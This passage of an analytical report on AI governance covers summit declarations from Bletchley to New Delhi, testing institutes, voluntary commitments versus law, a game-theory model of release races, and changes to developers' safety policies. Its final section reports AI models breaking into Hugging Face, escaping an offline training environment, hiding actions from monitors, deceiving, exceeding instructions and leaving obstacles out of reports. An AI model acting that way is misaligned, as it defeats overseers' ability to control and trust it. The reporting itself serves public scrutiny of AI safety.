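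Parliament has since become impatient. On 14 September, a week after the government's update, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The business committee had asked for an AI safety and security bill. A comprehensive bill would deal with more harms than one limited to a few developers, but it would probably take longer to draft and attract more opponents.

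Summit texts have played a small part in this debate. In July 2025, when the British government defended its refusal to sign the Paris statement, it still spoke of legislating. It did not claim that the companies' Seoul promises had made a law unnecessary, which would have been an awkward argument after it had rejected the Paris text as too weak.

### Whether the institutes' safety work shrank

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. The United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

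The American institute has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name is weak evidence of any change in its work, because on the day of the Accord Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Testing appears to have grown. The American institute made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, later renegotiated them, and added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model can do. The count is the institute's own, and it does not show how thorough the evaluations were or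 whether any developer delayed a release because of them.

The American institute's purpose has changed more than the amount of testing it does. Its current mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These examples don't include the loss of human control, a risk governments named at Bletchley and Seoul, although the institute has published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations. It also assesses foreign models, including one from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, the first Chinese company to accept the Seoul commitments.

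Under its mandate, the institute must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". It is therefore responsible both for testing models for danger and for resisting other countries' rules, which might include a British or European requirement that developers let outsiders test their models. Its technical results may be sound, but foreign officials have reason to be careful when it advises them on which rules are necessary.

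The British institute's access to models also improved after it was renamed. The threat to that access in September 2026 came from the White House, not from the institute's new mandate. The international network kept its members and continued its work after dropping "safety" from its name.

Testing for severe risks did not shrink after the institutes changed their names, though some people had feared that the new names meant the end of the institutes. The UK did give up its focus on bias, and the US tied its testing more closely to competition with other countries.

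### Whether voluntary promises replaced laws

The best evidence that promises have substituted for law comes from the White House. The administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation, and Trump instead praised "tremendous self-policing", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). On the day the companies signed the Accord, Vice President Vance spoke in favour of working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Before Bletchley, Sunak had made a similar argument for government testing.

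The New Delhi Declaration now offers some support for this approach. In it, governments stressed the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", as MeriTalk notes. But the same sentence also mentions "appropriate policy frameworks", so legislators could quote it in favour of a law. Trump cited no summit in his orders of December 2025 and June 2026, and the passages of the Accord that Republic World quotes do not mention Seoul.

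Voluntary promises have often come with plans for legislation. When the Biden administration announced its agreement with seven companies in 2023, it also promised to pursue a bipartisan law, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. California's legislators later cited voluntary frameworks as a reason to make reporting compulsory. Even the companies that signed the Accord wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The FRONTIER Act already contains many of the Accord's principles, including independent evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

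Opponents of particular laws have also mostly used arguments other than voluntary commitments. Trump objected to state laws by citing the race with adversaries and the burden of 50 sets of rules. In May 2026 the CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, saying it risked "creating a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. If voluntary commitments were the main reason for rejecting laws, they would probably appear more often in such letters and orders.

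Some developers even asked for binding rules. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines provision by provision. On 9 September the company called for mandatory national regulation (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). Less than three weeks later its president, Greg Brockman, signed the voluntary Accord. OpenAI therefore can't easily claim to regard promises as enough, though it accepted them when the government offered nothing stronger.

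A developer may have selfish reasons for wanting a federal law. The law could replace stricter state rules, as the first version of the FRONTIER Act would have done in three areas, or impose costs that smaller rivals struggle to pay. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competition. These motives are a reason to read a company's proposal carefully, but they don't show that the company secretly prefers no law.

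The Accord is still the most plausible case of substitution, because the president who endorsed it can also veto a bill. So far it has not visibly stopped one. Trahan strengthened the FRONTIER Act after the companies had signed, adding requirements for more incident reports and for disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models. The November elections explain the stronger bill better than the Accord does. Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, enough to pass a bill in the House but well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. If Trump vetoed such a bill and cited the companies' self-policing as his reason, that would be a clear case of a voluntary promise replacing a law.

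## The New Delhi summit of February 2026 and the plans for Geneva

At the fourth summit, in New Delhi, four of the six companies that signed the White House Accord seven months later made different promises, about statistics on how people use AI and about tests in neglected languages. The declaration that governments endorsed at the summit mentions neither safety nor risk.

### What India wanted

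India was the first country in the Global South to host a summit in the series. In December 2025, Indian minister Jitin Prasada said people should measure the summit's success by the lives it improved, not by the number of declarations, according to India's Press Information Bureau (2025). India does not develop frontier models, but DW reported that it wanted a say in how AI affects developing countries and on whose terms companies build it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says the summits' focus moved from the existential risks of frontier AI at Bletchley to its real-world impact in New Delhi.

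The organisers also opened the summit to the public. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) puts attendance at 300,000 and calls the event more of a trade show than a policy conference. Fortune reported that the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. The two largest pledges came from the Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani. Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years and Adani pledged $100 billion by 2035, so much of that money would arrive later than Vaishnaw suggested.

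### Seven themes and their voluntary initiatives

The copy of the New Delhi Declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has seven themes, each with at least one initiative.

| Theme | Initiative |
|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, on access to basic resources |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI |
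| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices, with a guidance note |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | Platform for exchanging knowledge and practices |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers; playbook on workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for efficient AI; playbook on infrastructure |

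Governments promised very little about any of these. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's account of the summit, describes the Charter as committing nations to expand affordable access. But in the Declaration, governments only "take note" of the Charter, which they call voluntary and non-binding. They offer no money or computing power.

The theme closest to the earlier summits is secure and trusted AI. Governments wrote that it remained important to understand "the potential security aspects" better but did not name any. At Bletchley they had named cyber-attacks, biotechnology and loss of control.

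On 21 February 2026 the Indian government announced 88 endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration, 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had raised the total to 91 by 24 February. By 31 May the ministry's list had 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Nigeria and South Africa, which both endorsed the Paris statement, are not on it.

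The Declaration was the first summit text since Bletchley that both the United States and China endorsed. Iran, Israel, Russia and Ukraine also endorsed it. Getting so many rivals to agree was a diplomatic success for India, but it was possible partly because the text requires almost nothing of them.

### Why the United States endorsed the text

Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, led the American delegation and told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He said AI governance must be local, and that centralised control in the name of safety makes tyranny more likely. He also complained of a "general atmosphere of fear" in international forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. But he did not reject all regulation, and said frameworks that protect the public interest, including regulatory ones, are necessary to earn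 people's trust (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

The Declaration's wording probably made it easy for him to sign, since the word "voluntary" appears ten times in about 900 words. According to Brookings, the endorsement may mean that Washington is open to voluntary cooperation even though it opposes binding international rules. That explanation fits Washington's refusal to sign in Paris less well, because the Paris statement was not binding either. But the Paris statement also committed governments to work on a UN dialogue, while the New Delhi text does not mention the UN.

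Kratsios argued that a focus on speculative risks keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. But the extra barriers he listed for those countries were a lack of finance and technical skill, and neither comes from safety rules for frontier developers. His remedies were loans and volunteers to help countries import American technology.

The most direct move towards lighter rules was a separate agreement, the "AI Opportunity Partnership", which India and the United States announced during the summit. Both sides pledged regulation that puts growth ahead of restriction, according to The Asia Group. The agreement did not repeal anything, but it could make a strict Indian law on frontier AI harder to propose, because opponents could call the law a breach of faith with Washington. Both governments already held this view of regulation, and the summit gave them an occasion to announce the pledge.

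### Counting safety, risk and innovation

The table shows how often four words occur in the four declarations, with the rate per thousand words in brackets.

| Text | Length in words | Safety | Risk | Innovation | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 1,135 | 12 (10.6) | 18 (15.9) | 2 (1.8) | 0 |
| Seoul, 2024 | 682 | 8 (11.7) | 4 (5.9) | 3 (4.4) | 0 |
| Paris, 2025 | 796 | 4 (5.0) | 1 (1.3) | 3 (3.8) | 1 (1.3) |
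| New Delhi, 2026 | 891 | 0 | 0 | 3 (3.4) | 10 (11.2) |

The Bletchley figures come from the UK government's copy of the Declaration. The Seoul figures come from the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) and cover the leaders' text but not its annex. The figures for the other two texts come from the copies published by the Prime Minister of Canada and India's Ministry of External Affairs. The counts exclude titles, headings and lists of endorsers. "Risk" includes "risks" and "risk-based", and "innovation" includes "pro-innovation".

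Governments clearly stopped using the language of danger. The change began before the Paris summit, where it is usually said to have started. The rate for "risk" had already fallen by almost two-thirds in Seoul, partly because the leaders there left the details to their ministers, who wrote about severe risks in a separate statement the next day.

"Innovation" hardly changed in frequency after Seoul, falling from 4.4 to 3.4 uses per thousand words, so it did not take the place of "safety". In texts this short, a single use of a word changes its rate by about one per thousand, so this decline means nothing. The fall in "risk" from 18 uses to none is too large to explain this way.

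Titles slightly inflate the Seoul count, since three of its eight uses of "safety" are in the names of a summit, a set of commitments and a statement. Governments can also discuss safety in other words, and in New Delhi they wrote of "secure" and "trustworthy" AI. Counting "safe" as well would not raise the New Delhi figure, because that word does not appear there either.

The number of times a summit text mentions risk is a poor measure of how strict it is. Governments at Bletchley wrote about risk more than at any other summit but set no threshold. The count also doesn't show what happened to the law. The European Commission gained its power to fine frontier developers less than six months after the EU endorsed a declaration that never mentions risk.

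### What the companies promised

On 19 February Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026) gives the fullest account of the wording.

The companies promised that by the next summit they would publish statistics on how people use their systems. The figures must be anonymous and aggregated, so a company might report the share of conversations about programming or schoolwork, but not what any one person asked. Companies can publish the figures directly or contribute them to an international project. Governments could use the results to plan training or see which jobs are changing.

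The companies also promised to test how well their systems work in different languages and cultures, and to develop tests for under-represented ones with local partners. The promise has no deadline, and each company chooses which "subset" of languages to cover, which tools and benchmarks to use, and which systems to test.

Published lists of the signatories differ. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian developers: Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket. The Asia Group adds Amazon and Cohere. All seven foreign companies had accepted the Seoul commitments. Neither list includes xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer.

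The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through existing channels, such as the OECD's reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima code. That would be an improvement on Seoul, where the companies named no place to report. But the OECD framework is voluntary, and a company that reported nothing would face no penalty.

The table sets the New Delhi promises against the eight numbered paragraphs of the Seoul text, as AGORA reproduces them.

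| Seoul paragraph | Promise in Seoul | Nearest promise in New Delhi |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks, including before release | Test performance in some languages |
| II | Set risk thresholds | None |
| III | Plan safeguards | None |
| IV | Stop if risks stay too high | None |
| V | Keep improving methods and safeguards | Help develop tests for under-represented languages |
| VI | Assign responsibility and resources | None |
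| VII | Tell the public how the company keeps its promises | Publish statistics on use |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders help to assess risks | Work with local partners on tests |

The matches are loose, because paragraph VII of the Seoul text has a company report on its own precautions, while the New Delhi statistics describe its customers. The new promises therefore left out the Seoul commitments without replacing them, since no company withdrew from those commitments in New Delhi. That same month, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own, and none of the other companies had to say at the summit whether it still stood by its promise to stop.

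Testing in more languages could still make models safer. Larkfield, the invented developer from the Seoul example, built a filter that blocks dangerous questions about biology. If its engineers tried the filter only in English, it might miss the same questions in Bengali. Repeating the biology experiment in Bengali would reveal this. But Larkfield could also satisfy the New Delhi text by testing its model only in Hindi, on school exam questions, without ever testing the filter.

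The promise on usage statistics is the easier one to check, because anyone can see in June 2027 who has published something. A company that already publishes such figures would have nothing new to do. A similar deadline set in Seoul prompted many signatories to publish frameworks, but eight of the 20 did not, so full compliance would be surprising.

### Access as an aim of governance

The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Fortune it was "a good sign" that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would begin a process leading to binding agreements in which governments ensure people's safety. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute was more critical. He said people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that these risks were missing from the official outcome.

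The texts support Brakel's view, but safety work continued around the summit without governments including it in the Declaration. Yoshua Bengio presented the second International AI Safety Report in New Delhi, as Brookings notes, and 15 research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere started a network for trustworthy AI.

Many participants would say that a summit can focus on access without giving up on governance. An AI health adviser that works well in English but badly in Amharic can harm people in Ethiopia even if it would never help anyone build a weapon, so testing it in Amharic is a safety measure for its users. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the commitment on languages the first of its kind and credit it to years of research and advocacy, though they acknowledge that it is not binding.

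Access to AI can also affect a country's power to regulate it. China and the United States together control roughly 90% of the world's computing infrastructure for AI, according to Fortune. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, told the summit that governments and hospitals need access to "the turn-on and turn-off button" of the systems they rely on. A country that depends entirely on a foreign supplier may hesitate to enforce its safety laws if the supplier can leave. Britain faced a mild form of this problem in September 2026, when it had difficulty getting American models to test.

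These are good reasons to treat inclusion as an aim of governance in its own right, and governments had already mentioned the digital divide at Bletchley. They are a weaker defence of the New Delhi Declaration, which does little for access either. In New Delhi, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked for a global AI fund of $3 billion, under 2% of the investment that Vaishnaw expected for India alone. Governments did not promise this fund in the Declaration.

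### The UN, the two largest powers and Geneva

Governments have meanwhile opened two other channels, one of which is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It grew out of the Global Digital Compact, which UN members agreed in 2024, and Brookings gives July 2026 as the date of its first forum. Because the UN includes almost every country, the Dialogue is better placed than a summit to hear from countries without an AI industry. But it would struggle to bind frontier developers while the United States, where most of them are based, publicly attacks it, as Kratsios did five months before the forum.

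The other channel is between Washington and Beijing. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

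An incident channel could be useful even if the two governments agree on nothing else. If an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other, officials could quickly explain that nobody had ordered an attack. The dialogue also gives China a part in talks on frontier AI, after it signed neither government text in Seoul. The summits deserve little credit for the dialogue, which came out of a meeting between the two presidents in a year of serious AI incidents. Both countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration, but almost three years later they had still not set up such a channel.

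On 12 August 2026 the Swiss government announced the broad outline of the Geneva summit, due in June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026). Switzerland has endorsed a text at each of the four summits, including the ministers' statement on severe risks in Seoul. Its officials could therefore use existing language to bring those risks back, though getting the United States and China to endorse the result would be harder.

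### Proposals to make the promises last

Each host has largely been free to drop its predecessor's unfinished work. The ministers in Seoul wanted proposals on risk thresholds ready for the Paris summit, but France gave the subject a two-hour side event. India's Declaration does not mention any earlier summit.

Velasco, Schuler and 12 colleagues, including Bengio (2026), blame informal structures, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, an Oxford Martin School briefing. They propose coordinating the agenda from one summit to the next, which would fill the most obvious gap. With such coordination, France would have had to report on the thresholds or explain why it had dropped them.

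A permanent secretariat would give the summits someone to receive promises and follow them up, which they now lack. Its staff could, for example, have written to the eight Seoul signatories that never published a framework and made their replies public. There is some evidence that permanent staff matter. The International AI Safety Report, which has a British secretariat, and the network of testing institutes, which Britain coordinates, both came out of the early summits and survived the change of agenda. But a secretariat would need funding and an agreement on whom its staff answer to, and the US objects to new international bodies.

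Velasco and colleagues also want two tracks of participation, so that a growing public event does not crowd out sustained work on frontier AI. This could revive the effort to agree on thresholds, which depends more on long negotiation than on an event with 300,000 visitors. But it would bring back the complaint that a few rich countries decide for everyone, unless countries without large developers had a real part in the frontier track.

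Their remaining proposal is to hold technical meetings alongside the summits. These could help experts agree on how to test for thresholds, since without that agreement nobody can tell whether a company has crossed one. The institutes' network already does some of this work, so separate meetings would add most if they brought its findings to the officials who negotiate the declarations.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that counts large AI companies among its partners, has promised to track progress on past and future summit commitments. In *Building Momentum*, a blog post published a week after the New Delhi summit, the group says people must be able to state what was agreed at each summit and how far it has been carried out. It also planned regular calls from spring 2026 to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts.

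A public record of this kind would fill part of the gap in checking, and it would not need any government's permission. METR and others already track the safety frameworks, but nobody has been responsible for tracking all the promises from all four summits. The record would have to attribute each promise correctly. The same post credits the New Delhi Declaration with passages on usage data and multilingual models that are actually in the companies' commitments, and a tracker that confused the two could not show who was responsible for each promise.

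Partnership on AI would also be judging some of its own partners, so it would have to publish its evidence for others to check. It could easily record which companies had released usage statistics, but it would need access to internal records to check whether they followed their safety frameworks.

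## Competition between developers and the promise to stop

A company can keep the Seoul promise to stop without losing anything until one of its models turns out to be too dangerous to release. By then a rival may be only weeks behind, and a company that holds its model back could lose customers, investors and staff. A simple game with two developers shows how strong this pressure can be and how large a penalty would be needed to overcome it.

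### A game with two developers

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from the Seoul example, has a single rival called Merrow. Each has finished a model that crosses its own risk threshold, and must decide whether to release it now or hold it back until the safeguards work, without knowing what the other will do. The points in the table stand for everything a developer wants, such as revenue, prestige and good staff.

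| | Merrow holds back | Merrow releases |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield holds back | 3 points each | Larkfield 0, Merrow 4 |
| Larkfield releases | Larkfield 4, Merrow 0 | 1 point each |

If Merrow holds back, Larkfield gets 4 points by releasing and 3 by holding back. If Merrow releases, Larkfield gets 1 point by releasing and 0 by holding back. So Larkfield gets one point more by releasing, whatever Merrow does. Merrow can reason the same way, so both release and get 1 point each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

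A promise to hold back doesn't change these numbers, so Larkfield would still gain a point by releasing alone even if it fully trusted Merrow's promise. If releasing alone were worth only 2 points, perhaps because customers avoid a developer that rushes, Larkfield would prefer to hold back as long as it trusted Merrow to do the same. A joint promise like the one in Seoul therefore works best if developers hurry mainly because they fear being second, and much less well if they also want to be first.

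Suppose a regulator fines any developer F points for releasing a model above the developer's own threshold, and detects a breach with probability q. A developer that releases then loses qF points on average. If its rival holds back, releasing is worth 4 − qF, against 3 for holding back. If its rival releases too, releasing is worth 1 − qF, against 0 for holding back. In both cases, holding back is better only if qF is greater than 1. The next table shows what happens with a fine of 4 points.

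| Chance of detection | Average loss from the fine | If the rival holds back | If the rival releases | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | Release 3.2, hold back 3 | Release 0.2, hold back 0 | Release |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | Release 2.8, hold back 3 | Release −0.2, hold back 0 | Hold back |

A fairly small improvement in detection reverses the decision, even if the fine stays the same. With a fine of 4 points, the regulator must catch more than one in four breaches. If it could catch at most one in five, the fine would have to exceed 5 points.

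The Seoul commitments carry no fine, so F is zero and better detection alone would change nothing in this game. Some laws now fine frontier developers, but outsiders can rarely see whether a company follows its own framework, which keeps q low. Whistleblowers and auditors may therefore improve compliance as much as a larger fine would.

### What the game leaves out

Real developers release models several times a year, so each can respond to what the other did last time. Suppose Larkfield and Merrow each hold back until the other breaks the rule, and after that both release every time. A developer that always holds back gets 3 points per round. One that breaks the rule gets 4 points once and 1 point in every later round. If a point in the next round is worth a fraction d of a point today, holding back is worth 3/(1 − d) in total and breaking the rule is worth 4 + d/(1 − d). Holding back is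 worth at least as much as breaking the rule if d is at least one-third. If d is one-half, for example, holding back is worth 6 points and breaking the rule is worth 5, so both developers have a reason to hold back even without a fine.

Repeated competition can restrain developers only if each can tell what the others have done and expects the race to continue. A developer that thinks its next model will decide the race, perhaps because that model could build its own successor, has little reason to care about later rounds, so this restraint is weakest when the models are most powerful.

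Customers, employees and investors can penalize a company for breaking a promise, and a company that has built its reputation on caution has more to lose. But they must first find out about the breach, and a very capable new model may attract more customers than the broken promise drives away.

The game also omits accidents. Suppose each premature release takes an average of 0.6 points from each developer, because an accident would bring distrust and stricter rules for the whole industry. Larkfield's gain from releasing falls from 1 point to 0.4. It still releases if there is no fine, but a fine of 4 points with a detection rate of 0.2 is now enough to stop it. If accidents took more than 1 point from it per release on average, Larkfield would hold back without a regulator. It would still ignore the harm to Merrow and the public, so self-interest would make it somewhat cautious, but less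 than everyone else would want.

### Clauses about rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. It wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI set four conditions for doing so. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

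The clause has some merit, because Merrow can't expect to enjoy its 4 points for long if it knows that Larkfield will relax its rules in response to a reckless release. Roughly the same rule makes holding back worthwhile in the repeated game. But the clause also lets the least careful developer influence how careful the others are. The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet once a dangerous model is on the market, because a second one may add little to the danger.

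Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause at the time. Two months earlier, OpenAI (2025) had said in an update for the Paris summit that it "remains committed to fulfilling the voluntary commitments made at previous summits".

Google DeepMind's 2025 revision similarly lets it take the risk from competitors' models into account. A company that reasons this way can release a model it considers dangerous if comparable ones are already available.

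### How Anthropic dropped its pledge

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In 2024 the company still described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

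Anthropic replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the entire industry should do. The industry recommendations are more ambitious, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

The gap between the lists is widest for models that could speed up AI research enough to fit two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic thinks a developer of such a model should make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to work on better security, keep logs of all critical development work and publish the results, but says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

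Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in some circumstances, which it lists in an appendix on competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
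| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no entry for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or too secretive for Anthropic to judge. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that situation, where the game predicts the strongest pressure to release. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the fourth revision after February's, still has the appendix.

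Anthropic's publicly stated reason was that it faced a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on all developers together. If careful companies paused while others continued, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

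This argument has some force. If Merrow is going to release a dangerous model anyway, Larkfield prevents only part of the danger by withholding its own. But the argument depends on Larkfield being the more careful of the two, and most developers probably believe this about themselves. If they all reason as Anthropic did, they may release models that none of them would have released alone. Anthropic could also have kept a narrower promise, for example to pause unless a rival had already released an equally dangerous model.

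In return for the flexibility, Anthropic accepted new duties. It will publish a risk report every three to six months and acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on a comparison with competitors to justify going ahead, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must approve the report. For its most capable models, an outside reviewer can criticise the company's decisions but not block them, and must comment publicly if the company has removed a lot from the published report.

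### Whether the change breaks paragraph IV

In paragraph IV of the Seoul text, companies promise to stop if no safeguards can keep a model's risks below its thresholds, with no exception for when rivals continue. Under its new policy, Anthropic could continue in that situation if the race were close, so the change looks like an advance breach of the promise.

On its stricter reading, the clause about evolving approaches does not cover a change made because of competition, which was Anthropic's main reason. Companies already faced competition in May 2024, and 16 of them made the promise together partly so that each would have some assurance that the others would keep it. A company that leaves because the others might not keep the promise removes that assurance.

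Anthropic has several good answers. It published the new policy with its reasons, which is all the clause requires if read literally. It also gave a scientific reason, that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests and safeguards future models will need. Paragraph II lets companies define thresholds by almost any factor, so a company could arguably set its threshold by the risk its model adds beyond that of models its rivals have already released. Finally, removing a pledge from a policy is different from releasing a dangerous model, so Anthropic could drop the pledge in February and still keep the Seoul promise whenever it had to decide whether to release one.

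The last answer is the best one, so the change in policy did not itself breach paragraph IV. But Anthropic has reserved the right to do what it promised in Seoul not to do, and it cited competition rather than anything it had learned about its models. That is cause for concern even though Anthropic has not yet broken the promise. Anthropic explained the change without mentioning the Seoul commitments, so it neither relied on the clause about evolving approaches nor withdrew from paragraph IV.

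OpenAI's clause is somewhat easier to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, because the company may relax its requirements only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It still has the same weakness, because a rival's conduct can change what the company must do.

### Pauses and withheld releases in 2026

In the months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, both companies slowed their work several times.

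| Date | What the company did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical cyber level in its own framework |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused frontier training | A model had found a way out of its offline environment |
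| 28 September | OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on its own alignment tests |
| November 2026 to January 2027 | Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | A higher standard that it had set itself |

None of these reasons is a summit commitment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the August measures most fully. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, on the latest models it intended to deploy. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the largest planned run restarted on 28 August.

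The new precautions included monitoring, which OpenAI estimated uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A rival that skipped the monitoring would save all that computing power.

On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyber-attacks, the highest in its framework and the one at which it had promised to halt further development. OpenAI halted a significant share of the Astra work until that work could meet stricter security requirements, but continued some training and testing that already met them. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether the new controls were adequate, and OpenAI made that judgement itself.

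OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. It limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The threshold therefore delayed some of the work and affected how OpenAI released the model, but it did not prevent the release.

On 20 September a model exploited a faulty setting to get out of the "offline world" of saved web pages in which OpenAI trains its models, according to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI stopped frontier training that day, had teams of its own AI agents look for other ways out, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October.

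The public learned of this only on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. For three weeks, a rival that wanted to pause for as long as OpenAI did would not have known that OpenAI had resumed training. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes.

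OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra after testing it comes closest to what paragraph IV describes. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company withheld the model because it was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not make such decisions alone.

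OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after announcing that it would withhold GPT-6.1. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's assessment that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. It was also the first model OpenAI had released that met the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they do not show how much safer GPT-6.2 is than the withheld GPT-6.1.

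The next day OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), in which it said it holds back models when it needs more time to meet "our safety standards". That fairly describes the GPT-6.1 decision, but OpenAI both writes those standards and decides when a model has met them.

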